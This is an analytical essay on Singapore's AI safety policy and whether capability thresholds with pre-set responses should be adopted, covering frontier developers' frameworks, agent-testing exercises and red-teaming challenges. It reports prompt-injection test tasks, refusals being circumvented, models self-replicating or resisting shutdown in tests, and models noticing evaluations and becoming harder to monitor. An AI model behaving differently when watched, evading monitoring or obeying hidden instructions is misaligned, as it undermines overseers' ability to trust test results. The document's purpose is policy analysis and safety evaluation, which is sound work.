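Bengio and colleagues wrote in more worrying circumstances. Several developers had reported that they could no longer rule out a "high" risk of their models helping with biological weapons. Models that anyone could download were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The contributors warned that a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible "within months or years".

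They also mention thresholds more often, and in more places.

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of thresholds | Markers for further intervention | Early warnings or red lines |
| Who might share them | "Actors" | Companies and governments |
| Dangerous capabilities | Better tests | Better tests, and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Loss of control | Better risk assessment | Clear red lines that people can apply in practice |
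| Reach | Mainly risk assessment | Agreed risk thresholds in every policy area |
| AI that developers use internally | No separate discussion | Ways for authorities to learn of uses that cross regulatory thresholds |
| Societal resilience | A topic within control | A fourth part of the agenda |
| Metrology | Its own section | No separate section |

In the passage on dangerous capabilities, the contributors ask for practical thresholds that show when a model's abilities pose an unacceptable risk "in a certain use case". Such thresholds could bring the developers' approach and the Singapore government's closer together. A model with expert knowledge of viruses might be acceptable in a vaccine laboratory that checks its staff but unacceptable in a free chatbot, and a rule could take both the ability and the use into account. Such a rule would not cover theft of the model, though, because a thief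 would ignore the permitted use.

For biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues want to combine thresholds with uplift studies, which compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. Suppose 5 out of 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory task using only the internet, and 15 out of 100 complete it with a model's help. The uplift is 10 percentage points. A practical threshold would specify how much uplift is too much and on which tasks, but Bengio and colleagues don't propose a figure.

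The Singapore Consensus calls for "operationalizable" red lines, meaning that a tester could tell whether a model had crossed one. These red lines concern loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Readers are referred to the section on loss of control for details. That section lists useful warning signs to track, including whether a model can copy itself or resist being shut down, but it does not define any red lines.

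One of the works they cite is a 2024 paper by Pan Xudong and colleagues, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. Pan also contributed to the 2026 edition. Yet Bengio and colleagues treat such experiments as early evidence about particular abilities, not as proof that today's systems could cause a full loss of control. Both views can be right, because a model may copy itself in a test environment and still be easy to stop in the real world. But a government cannot use a line to decide when to act if one group thinks models have already crossed it and others treat it as an early warning.

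The contributors call for agreed thresholds in all seven of their policy areas, which include child safety and mental health as well as weapons and loss of control. That is broader than anything in the developers' frameworks. A chatbot that encouraged a few vulnerable users to harm themselves would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. For such cases, an agreed threshold might look more like the "hard gate" in IMDA's starter kit.

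The passage on internal use comes closest to discussing regulation. Developers often use their most capable models inside the company first, including to build and test new ones. The prototype in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal model. Bengio and colleagues suggest research into secure systems that would give outside authorities more information about internal uses that "meet thresholds triggering regulatory requirements".

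The proposal assumes that a government has already set such thresholds, which Singapore has not done. The contributors add that even basic measures of how far AI has automated AI research still need work, which fits Anthropic's difficulty in making its threshold for automated research usable. They suggest tracking how much research effort comes from people and how much from AI, and whether safety research is keeping pace with progress in capabilities.

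The new fourth part, societal resilience, covers preparing for failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. It includes patching software faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing incident reports. This supports the government's argument for stronger defences, but the contributors present resilience as an addition to prevention, not a reason to give up on thresholds.

Thresholds could even make it easier to build resilience. If a closed model crossed a biological threshold in January and open models were 3 to 12 months behind, an open model with the same ability might appear between April and the following January. Hospitals and DNA suppliers would know roughly how long they had to prepare. If there were no threshold, or if a company kept its threshold private, they might learn of the danger only when the open model came out.

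### Ten principles for AI agents

With the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues published a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. They compared developers' practices with official guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and identified ten principles. The bank's refund agent illustrates these principles.

| Principle | What it could mean for the refund agent |
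|---|---|
| Least privilege | It can open only the account of the customer it is serving |
| Traceable identity | Each refund shows which agent made it and on whose authority |
| Auditability | A log that nobody can quietly alter records every step |
| Validated deployment | The bank tests the agent and extends its powers in stages |
| Adversarial resilience | Testers attack it, for example with instructions hidden in messages |
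| Multi-agent stability | Its mistakes do not spread to the bank's other agents |
| Runtime assurance | The bank checks that it still behaves as it did when approved |
| Interruptibility | Staff can stop it and reverse its refunds, and it cannot disable the switch |
| Legibility | Staff can understand why it made a refund |
| Human oversight | A person reviews risky or irreversible actions |

Some of these principles have wide support. IMDA, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, China's industry ministry and American standards officials all recommend limiting agents' permissions, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all isolate their agents from other systems. This agreement is better evidence for mutual interest than the comparison with aircraft, because it comes from AI companies and from rival countries. But limiting permissions is an old practice in computer security and costs a company far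 less than delaying a model, so agreement on it does not show that the same parties would agree on capability thresholds.

Unlike the main report, the companion report also includes specific responses. It describes a "containment ladder" from IBM. If an agent behaves oddly, the system first slows down its use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and in critical cases shuts it down for good. Amazon's cloud business recommends systems that automatically reduce an agent's freedom after a security problem. These are if-then rules with increasingly strong responses, though like IMDA's approval rule, they apply to an agent's actions and not to a model's abilities.

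A framework from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, comes closer to the developers' approach. The *Agentic Risk and Capability Framework* sorts agents' capabilities into cognitive, interaction and operational ones, and uses them to assess risks and decide how to deploy an agent. As the contributors describe it, though, the framework distinguishes kinds of ability, such as acting on other systems, rather than levels of ability.

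Human oversight is the principle most familiar from IMDA's own guidance. IMDA wants organisations to consider requiring human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and actions that cross limits users have set. The companion report adds evidence that careless approvals are a problem, citing warnings that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity gave American officials. Bengio and colleagues therefore favour giving reliable agents more freedom over time and saving human attention for riskier decisions.

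The contributors call their findings exploratory. They leave out risks that come from the underlying model unless its use in an agent makes them worse. They also leave out agents that work exactly as their engineers intended and effectively pursue the wrong goals.

### No number, no required response, nobody bound

The Consensus covers capabilities more fully than the other five parts of an if-then commitment. The 2026 edition lists assistance with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as manipulation, deception, AI research and autonomy. It also discusses suitable tests, including uplift studies and tests of models without their usual refusals.

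Both editions of the Singapore Consensus describe a promising way for outside evaluators to test a model without direct access to its internal parameters and without the developer knowing exactly which tests they ran. This would protect trade secrets and make the tests harder to game. The contributors think such a system is possible, but they do not say who should run it or which developers would have to take part.

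Both editions lack the other three parts. Neither gives a number for any threshold, or even a description as specific as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. The required response is "specific action such as mitigation", which could range from adding a filter to stopping development. Neither edition has a rule for a model that crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready.

The Consensus is not binding either. The organisers wrote in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI) that they wanted it to encourage discussion and international research. The scientists deliberately excluded policy, so it would be unfair to fault them for not writing a law, but it would also be a mistake to treat their agreement as Singapore's policy. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2026, the month of the second edition, MDDI named no threshold.

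The Consensus is therefore better evidence that Singapore has postponed thresholds than that it has replaced them with application testing. A government that thought such testing made thresholds unnecessary would have had little reason to organise two conferences whose participants asked for thresholds. It might still have hosted the conferences for other reasons, such as prestige or good relations with both America and China.

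### Can a research agenda delay decisions?

The researchers asked for work on red lines and thresholds in 2025 and again in 2026. In between, developers' own tests led to more serious warnings about biological weapons. Neither edition says what finding would be enough for a government to act, so an official could always use the unfinished research as an excuse to wait. The ministry's promise in February to wait for standards to mature has the same weakness.

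The contributors are aware of this danger. Both editions discuss an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence has its own drawbacks. In 2025 they warned that waiting could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce a risk. In 2026 they added that it could lead to the systematic neglect of certain risks, and cited *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Stephen Casper, who wrote that paper with two others, was also a lead writer of the second edition.

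The researchers want risk assessments that work with incomplete evidence, like those used in nuclear safety, so that action doesn't have to wait until the research is finished. They think improving the tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months. Research can also make a decision easier, because a government with a reliable uplift study can defend a threshold against a company that calls it arbitrary.

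So the objection is a fairer criticism of how governments might use the Consensus than of the researchers. One remedy would be to agree in advance on when to stop waiting. Singapore, for example, could commit to adopting a provisional biological threshold once two independent laboratories had measured similar uplift from the same model. Such an if-then commitment would not require perfect measurement.

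The researchers conclude that science is only one obstacle, and not necessarily the main one. The 2025 edition called technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient". Bengio and colleagues write much more bluntly that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Researchers had predicted some kinds of incidents for years and known how to reduce them, but market incentives had not been enough to prevent them.

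If companies sometimes ignore methods that already work, they may also ignore a better test, which weakens the case for relying on voluntary guidance. The contributors do not name a law or penalty that would change this, as doing so would have taken them into policy. They do ask policymakers to set up more transparency and reporting by frontier developers, so that researchers can study the risks. Governments could require such reports before anyone agreed on a threshold, whereas Singapore's proposed pilot is voluntary.

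## The case for thresholds with responses fixed in advance

The Singapore Consensus calls for thresholds but does not say what should follow when a model crosses one. Supporters of if-then commitments think the response matters at least as much as the threshold. In their view, a test result restrains a company only if the company has already said how it will respond.

Suppose a developer is three weeks from releasing a model and expects $2 billion in sales. A test then shows that the model can break into half of the well-defended systems in a trial. If the company has never said how many would be too many, its managers will interpret the result knowing what a strict reading would cost. They can find reasons to doubt the test, such as unrealistic trial systems, and some of those reasons may be good. If the company had announced a year earlier that a third was too many, its managers would have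 to explain any change to that limit in public. They would also have had a year to prepare safeguards.

### The argument for deciding early

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original proposal, made the case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Karnofsky uses the word "tripwire" for a capability that triggers a response. In the main example, a model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. That person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

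A developer whose model reached this tripwire could offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both should not even keep the model.

Karnofsky thinks such a promise could appeal to people who disagree about how close the danger is. People who think the danger is near would get protection soon, and those who doubt it will ever come would give up little beyond the cost of testing. With the promise in place, test designers also know which question to answer. The company has time to prepare too, which matters because good security takes years to build. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its ASL-3 standard in time.

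Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to "stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities". An early promise constrains a company more than no promise, but the Carnegie Endowment paper calls for regulation, and probably international coordination, in the long run. Companies' promises are meant as prototypes to show governments what works before they write rules. This has gone fairly well. According to GovAI, developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

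The idea also has support among the scientists Singapore invited. According to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science* in 2024. Bengio later helped organise both editions of the Consensus.

The commitments also suit companies other than the American giants. METR's list of developers with frameworks includes Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists six companies, among them Mistral and Zhipu, that promised a framework by signing the Seoul commitments and have not published one. IBM, a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, has only summarised its existing practices.

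Since the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI has argued for a stricter version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company then proposed industry-wide rules, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going further. OpenAI wants the rules to apply to the whole industry because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. It wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or how a model would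 pass.

### What the argument implies for Singapore

Karnofsky's argument is compatible with voluntary guidance. In 2024, he thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he instead suggested that AI safety institutes publish non-binding advice on the commitments developers should make, as a check on what companies chose for themselves. Officials could also ask developers where their tripwires were. Singapore had named its own institute four months earlier and could have done either without passing a law.

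The criticism is that Singapore's guidance sets out many tests but few consequences. On this view, waiting for better standards is a weak excuse, because a government can say what should happen if a danger arrives without believing that the danger is close. Karnofsky also expected the waiting to end at some point. The paper's example timeline has industry standards and outside audits becoming more important after one or two years, and regulation becoming possible after "two or so", which would be about now.

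But Karnofsky also concedes that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, which people may handle better by reacting to problems as they notice them. Much of Singapore's guidance is about harms of this kind, such as wrong bank fees and unfair hiring decisions. The criticism of Singapore's guidance therefore applies mainly to sudden, severe dangers such as a biological attack.

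### The six parts in Singapore's documents

The table shows which of the six parts of an if-then commitment appear in Singapore's main documents and tools. "Partly" often means that a document applies the part to an application or an agent's action, whereas a developer's commitment applies it to a model. For example, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) finds that Singapore's framework for agents classifies risks by the harm a malfunctioning agent could cause, which is different from listing dangerous abilities.

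| Part | 2024 framework | AI Verify tools | 2026 framework for agents | Both editions of the Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named capability | Partly: it mentions autonomous replication and long-horizon planning, but only as research topics | No: the tools look for faults in applications, such as data leaks | No: it is about risky actions and their harms | Yes: for example, substantial help with cyberattacks |
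| Threshold | No: it leaves room for policymakers to set one | Partly: companies set pass marks for their applications | Partly: it singles out high-stakes or irreversible actions | No: both ask for thresholds and set none |
| Test | Partly: it covers benchmarks and red teaming, but has no test for dangerous capabilities | Partly: companies test applications with the safeguards on | Partly: companies test how an agent does its job | Partly: both discuss methods, but neither settles on a test |
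| Required safeguard | No: it does not describe the "additional oversight measures" | Partly: IMDA recommends fixing the worst failures | Partly: a person reviews the action, but the model stays the same | No: "specific action" could mean almost anything |
| Rule if the safeguard is not ready | No: it does not consider the case | Partly: a company should keep fixing an application until it passes a hard gate | Partly: the action has to wait, but the model's release does not | No: neither edition considers the case |
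| Someone to check | Partly: it calls for accredited testers, but nobody has to use them | Partly: five accredited firms test applications for companies that hire them | No: deployers check their own agents | Partly: both describe secure testing by outsiders, but not who should do it |

The only unqualified "yes" is for the capabilities named in the Consensus, which is not government policy. OpenAI's framework includes something for every row, but its thresholds are vague and most of the checking is internal.

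Singapore could not get a complete commitment by combining these documents, because they cover different things. The Consensus covers what a model can do, the starter kit for language-model applications covers what a chatbot answers, and the framework for agents covers what an agent is about to do. For example, a rule that a person must approve large payments does not apply to hacking, even when combined with a document that mentions hacking.

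A full row of entries would not prove that a commitment was good, either. METR (2025) published a model safety framework that any company can copy, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, but warned that it did not believe the text would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

### One dangerous model under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer has almost finished training a model called Kestrel. The developer sets up copies of 40 well-defended systems, including hospital networks and payment systems, and tells a version of Kestrel, one that rarely refuses requests, to break into them. It gets into 22 without human help, often through flaws nobody knew about.

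Under a framework like OpenAI's, the company compares this result with its Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. If the company's leaders conclude that Kestrel is Critical, they must halt development until they have specified suitable safeguards, and hold back the release until those safeguards are in place.

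Now suppose the developer has no such framework but follows all of Singapore's voluntary guidance. The 2023 catalogue of tests advises developers to check whether a frontier model poses extreme risks, so the developer runs the same trial and gets the same result, 22 out of 40.

The two approaches diverge once the developer has the result. Singapore's guidance has no threshold to compare the 22 with. The developer can put the result on Kestrel's "food label" and consider disclosing more, but no document advises it to delay the release or names an agency to which it must report the result. The developer adds the usual refusals and puts Kestrel on sale.

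The bank from the earlier examples then chooses Kestrel for its refund agent. It limits the agent to one customer's account at a time and requires a person to approve large transfers. It also hires an accredited tester, who runs 300 prompts and finds no leaks. The bank has done everything right, and its customers are fairly safe from its agent.

Meanwhile, a criminal opens an account with Kestrel's developer, gets around the model's refusals and uses it to attack a hospital. The bank's precautions make no difference, because the criminal never uses the bank's agent. The hospital may have binding security duties under the Cybersecurity Act and may stop the attack. If it doesn't, the authorities will learn about Kestrel's capabilities from the damage.

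Singapore's approach would have worked better if the criminal had used an open model from a company with no framework, or if the harm had been a refund to the wrong person. Kestrel therefore supports adding thresholds to Singapore's guidance but does not support dropping the tests of applications.

A real case from August 2026 resembles the first half of this story. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI did not halt all development, but it took these steps before it confirmed the classification in September.

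The case is good evidence that a threshold can quickly change what a company does, but it is less clear how much of the change was due to the threshold alone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the company's further changes later that month both to Astra's abilities and to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved another unreleased model. A company in that position might have tightened its security even without a threshold.

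### Vague thresholds and companies as their own judges

Kestrel's result also shows how much room for interpretation a threshold can leave. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and 22 out of 40 may or may not count as many. A manager who wanted to release the model could point to the 18 systems that withstood the attacks, or argue that copies in a test are easier to attack than real systems.

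Anthropic found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that developers' risk thresholds are often implicit. Readers have to infer them from what a company does, such as restricting access or delaying a release, because the company has not tied them to measurable evidence of harm. A threshold inferred this way is little more than a description of the response, which defeats the purpose of deciding early.

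Karnofsky's answer is to leave a margin and respond when tests suggest that a model is getting close to a threshold. Anthropic did something similar on 10 November 2026, when it said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

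Five days earlier, METR had published its own assessment after seeing some of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubled pace. An outside evaluator had thus found signs in existing data of something that Anthropic attributed to its expectations. Both could be right, since METR's estimate covered only certain tasks, but the wording of the threshold does not settle the matter.

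Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, either, because its current policy makes any delay depend on where its competitors stand. The main effect so far has been more scrutiny, but Anthropic limited this by redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

The second difficulty is that companies mostly judge their own models. Outsiders may not even know who does the judging. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. METR compared developers' policies in March 2025 and found that three expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties. OpenAI's embedded assessors and METR's access to Anthropic go further, but both companies could end these arrangements.

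Companies have a mixed record on earlier voluntary promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies were most committed to measures that show where content came from, such as watermarks, and least committed to securing their models against theft. Security against theft would be one of the most important safeguards for a model like Kestrel, because a thief could remove its refusals.

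### Commitments that changed under pressure

Developers revised their commitments in 2025 and 2026 as competition grew, which is the best evidence against the claim that promises made early are harder to weaken later.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the April 2025 version as having stronger requirements for reducing risks. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* pointed out that the new version also let OpenAI adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Karnofsky had suggested escape clauses of this kind for early commitments, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a careless one take the lead. But such a clause weakens the commitment when competition is fiercest, which is when the commitment was supposed to help.

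Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its general commitment to pause. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless.

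People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that the original policy clearly read as unconditional. This person had talked to Anthropic employees and did not remember any of them saying that the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones.

OpenAI began rewriting its framework within two weeks of finding that Astra might have crossed the framework's highest threshold. The timing looks bad, because a company that can change a rule after seeing the result has not really settled anything beforehand. But a revision can also make a rule stricter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared the new version,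 so the company was delaying its own development to make the changes.

Some critics think developers should act as if they had committed to the thresholds that people would have set years ago. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing in 2020 might well have called for a pause once AI showed signs of deception, and that AI models have now shown such signs or come close. But people in 2020 knew much less about these systems, so some of their thresholds would have been in the wrong place. A good system needs a way to correct thresholds, and someone other than the company to approve the correction, at least when a model is about to cross the threshold.

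The claim that early promises resist commercial pressure is only partly true. Written promises did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from changing their policies, but they made the changes easy to see. Critics could compare Anthropic's old text with the new one and identify exactly what had been removed. Nobody could do the same with the Singapore government's promise to regulate "where necessary and effective", because it is too general to break. This is a modest advantage of thresholds, since noticing a broken promise does not make a model safer. It also supports Karnofsky's view that the promises eventually need the force of law.

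### What analysts say about Singapore

Few published assessments of Singapore's policy focus on capability thresholds. The closest is a summary of a closed workshop that the AI safety organisation Concordia AI held with the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore in December 2024. More than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries took part. According to the summary, AI companies and bodies that assess risk should develop "clear thresholds that trigger enhanced safety mitigation measures", and developers must respond according to how serious the breach is. The summary also says that formal testing standards may be premature. Participants do not necessarily agree with every point, and the foundation's role as co-host does not make the summary government policy.

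Concordia AI published a longer study, *State of AI Safety in Singapore*, in July 2025. According to an event page, *AI Governance Talk*, the study mainly argues that small states with limited resources can still help shape AI safety norms. Concordia AI's staff later helped write the 2026 Consensus, so the organisation is not a detached observer.

Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* looks at Singapore's system as a whole and divides it into existing laws, new laws passed quickly to address particular problems, and an "assurance layer" that helps companies show how they have tested their systems. According to the institute, the premise is that demonstrable trust can partly substitute for a general AI law. An Asia Times opinion piece is more enthusiastic and argues that a company using AI Verify gains credibility with Singaporean, American and European regulators at once.

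*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) is less favourable, finding that Singapore's approach depends heavily on voluntary adoption and does not itself create penalties or a general right to redress. Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics*, criticises the 2025 Consensus for leaving out policy, because cultural and political considerations help determine what counts as "safety" and "risk".

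Assurance cannot replace a capability threshold while nobody in Singapore's schemes tests a model like Kestrel without its safeguards. The Tech for Good Institute's description best supports the view that Singapore has replaced thresholds with something else, and assurance probably can do part of what a general AI law would do, such as giving customers a reason to trust a bank's chatbot.

The workshop with Concordia AI is hard to reconcile with replacement. IMDA later co-hosted a closed meeting for frontier developers, AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop*, before the 2026 Consensus. It included a 70-minute session called "Stress-Testing Safety Thresholds". Both events fit postponement better, as do the two conferences behind the Consensus. But the 2024 summary weakens the ministry's main reason for postponing, because it called for thresholds with required responses even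 though it accepted that testing standards were not ready.

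## Whether present tests are reliable enough to trigger obligations

Singapore's digital ministry and the supporters of thresholds agree that present tests are weak but draw opposite conclusions. People who want to wait argue that a weak test is not a sound basis for a rule. A faulty benchmark could make one developer lose months of sales while a more dangerous rival passes, and the first company harmed this way would have good grounds to challenge the rule. Supporters of thresholds reply that a weak test is a reason to trigger obligations at a lower score, just as an engineer who is unsure of a beam's strength builds the bridge with a thicker one. The dispute depends on how large the tests' errors are and whether the tests mostly err in one direction.

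### Testing agents in nine languages

Singapore has helped to produce some of the best evidence on how reliable present tests are. Its AI safety institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the European Commission still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Members of the network test the same models together to find out where their methods go wrong. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on testing models in different languages, according to Singapore AISI. The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents.

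*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a joint testing exercise on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

The testers gave two agents 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Some were harmless but led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. Others were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated. Singapore ran the tests on Moonshot. Two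 other models then judged the agents' actions, as did people fluent in each language.

| Model | Role | Measure | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | Agent | Tasks passed | About 33–57% |
| B (smaller, open) | Agent | Tasks passed | About 14–35% |
| C (larger, closed) | Judge | Disagreement with people | 15–36% |
| D (smaller, open) | Judge | Disagreement with people | 23–41% |

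The AI judges' errors are a serious problem for any rule that relies on automated grading. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. People recognised the request as malicious, but the judges classified it as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. The judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. When lenient errors outnumber strict ones, the total makes an agent look safer than it is.

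The human markers were also an imperfect standard. They disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess.

The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful instruction, but it could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using its tools badly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Model B's average pass rate of 23% therefore does not mean it did harm in the other 77%. If a law used this score to trigger obligations, a developer could improve its result by making the agent better with tools, without making it less likely to commit fraud.

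The sample was also small. Seah and colleagues point out that a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks, and that each agent attempted each task once. At a pass rate of 46%, which was Model A's average, 156 tasks give a 95% interval of about 38% to 54%, too wide to separate languages that differ by a few points. But Model A did better than Model B in every language and passed twice as many tasks on average, so the test could still detect a large difference.

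South Korea checked how much the results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Its testers ran Model A five times at each of 11 temperatures and found no significant difference. They also found that larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, except for one large model in the fraud tasks. The testers could not explain this exception but suspected that the AI judge had mislabelled some answers.

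Agents did much worse than chatbots had in the previous exercise. In the earlier tests, the best pass rates for particular risks reached about 99%. The best for agents were about 60–70%, lower than the rate for the weakest category in the earlier tests. Seah and colleagues warn that the models and topics differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a developer that had tested its model only in conversation would probably have been too confident about how it would perform as an agent.

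Many of the testers' lessons were practical. A simulated search tool for the code-sharing site GitHub rejected commands that work on the real site, so agents kept using it incorrectly. Some translators changed a person's name in a task but not in the matching tool. The network recommends using realistic tools, agreeing early on borderline tasks, testing the instructions for AI judges, and reviewing every step an agent takes as well as the result. A regulator would need to do all this before basing a penalty on a score.

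These problems matter less for some dangerous capabilities. The fraud and leakage tests measured how agents behave, and grading behaviour often takes judgement. A test of hacking ability can be simpler to grade, because the tester can hide a file on a protected computer and check whether the model retrieves it. The exercise is therefore better evidence against strict rules on agents' behaviour than against a threshold for cyberattacks.

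### Red teaming for cultural bias

IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a different kind of test in November and December 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), they invited 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to Singapore to try to get biased answers from four language models. Another 308 people took part online. The models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages.

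The experts played ordinary users and wrote in English and their own languages. They flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted answers. Flattering questions worked well at eliciting biased answers. For example, a model might refuse to say which province in South Korea has the ugliest people but readily name the one with the prettiest.

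The experts needed only one message for 86.1% of the successes, but the scoring encouraged short attempts because IMDA wanted to turn them into benchmarks later. The language figure has a similar problem, since it partly reflects which language each expert wrote in best.

The annotators rejected about two in five of the flagged answers, and the share varied considerably between countries. Many cases were hard to decide. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, one model suggested cities in Bihar. An expert flagged this as too narrow, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Other prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and it may simply have picked whichever came first.

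This exercise could not support a threshold such as "no more than 5% biased answers". Each expert wrote different prompts for each model, so the red teamers' 1,335 successes do not give a failure rate, and the models' results are not comparable. Red teaming suits a rule that allows no failures, like the hard gates in IMDA's starter kit, because a single confirmed failure breaks it. But finding no failures does not show that a model meets the rule, because the red teamers may have run out of time or ideas.

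IMDA repeated the challenge, this time testing for data leaks from applications. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries. Weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*. Because the pattern appeared in two exercises that tested different risks, it is less likely to be an accident of how the first was scored. A developer that tests only in English should therefore leave a larger margin for error.

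### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves outside tests.

The network's testers saw a few cases in 2025. In English, they counted at least two for Model A and five for Model B. One agent invented an identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

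Newer models suspect far more often that they are being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one test, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

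A model can consider the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or behave the same way regardless, so the 96% does not mean that 96% of the results were wrong. Anthropic measured something closer to an effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would need to know both to correct a score.

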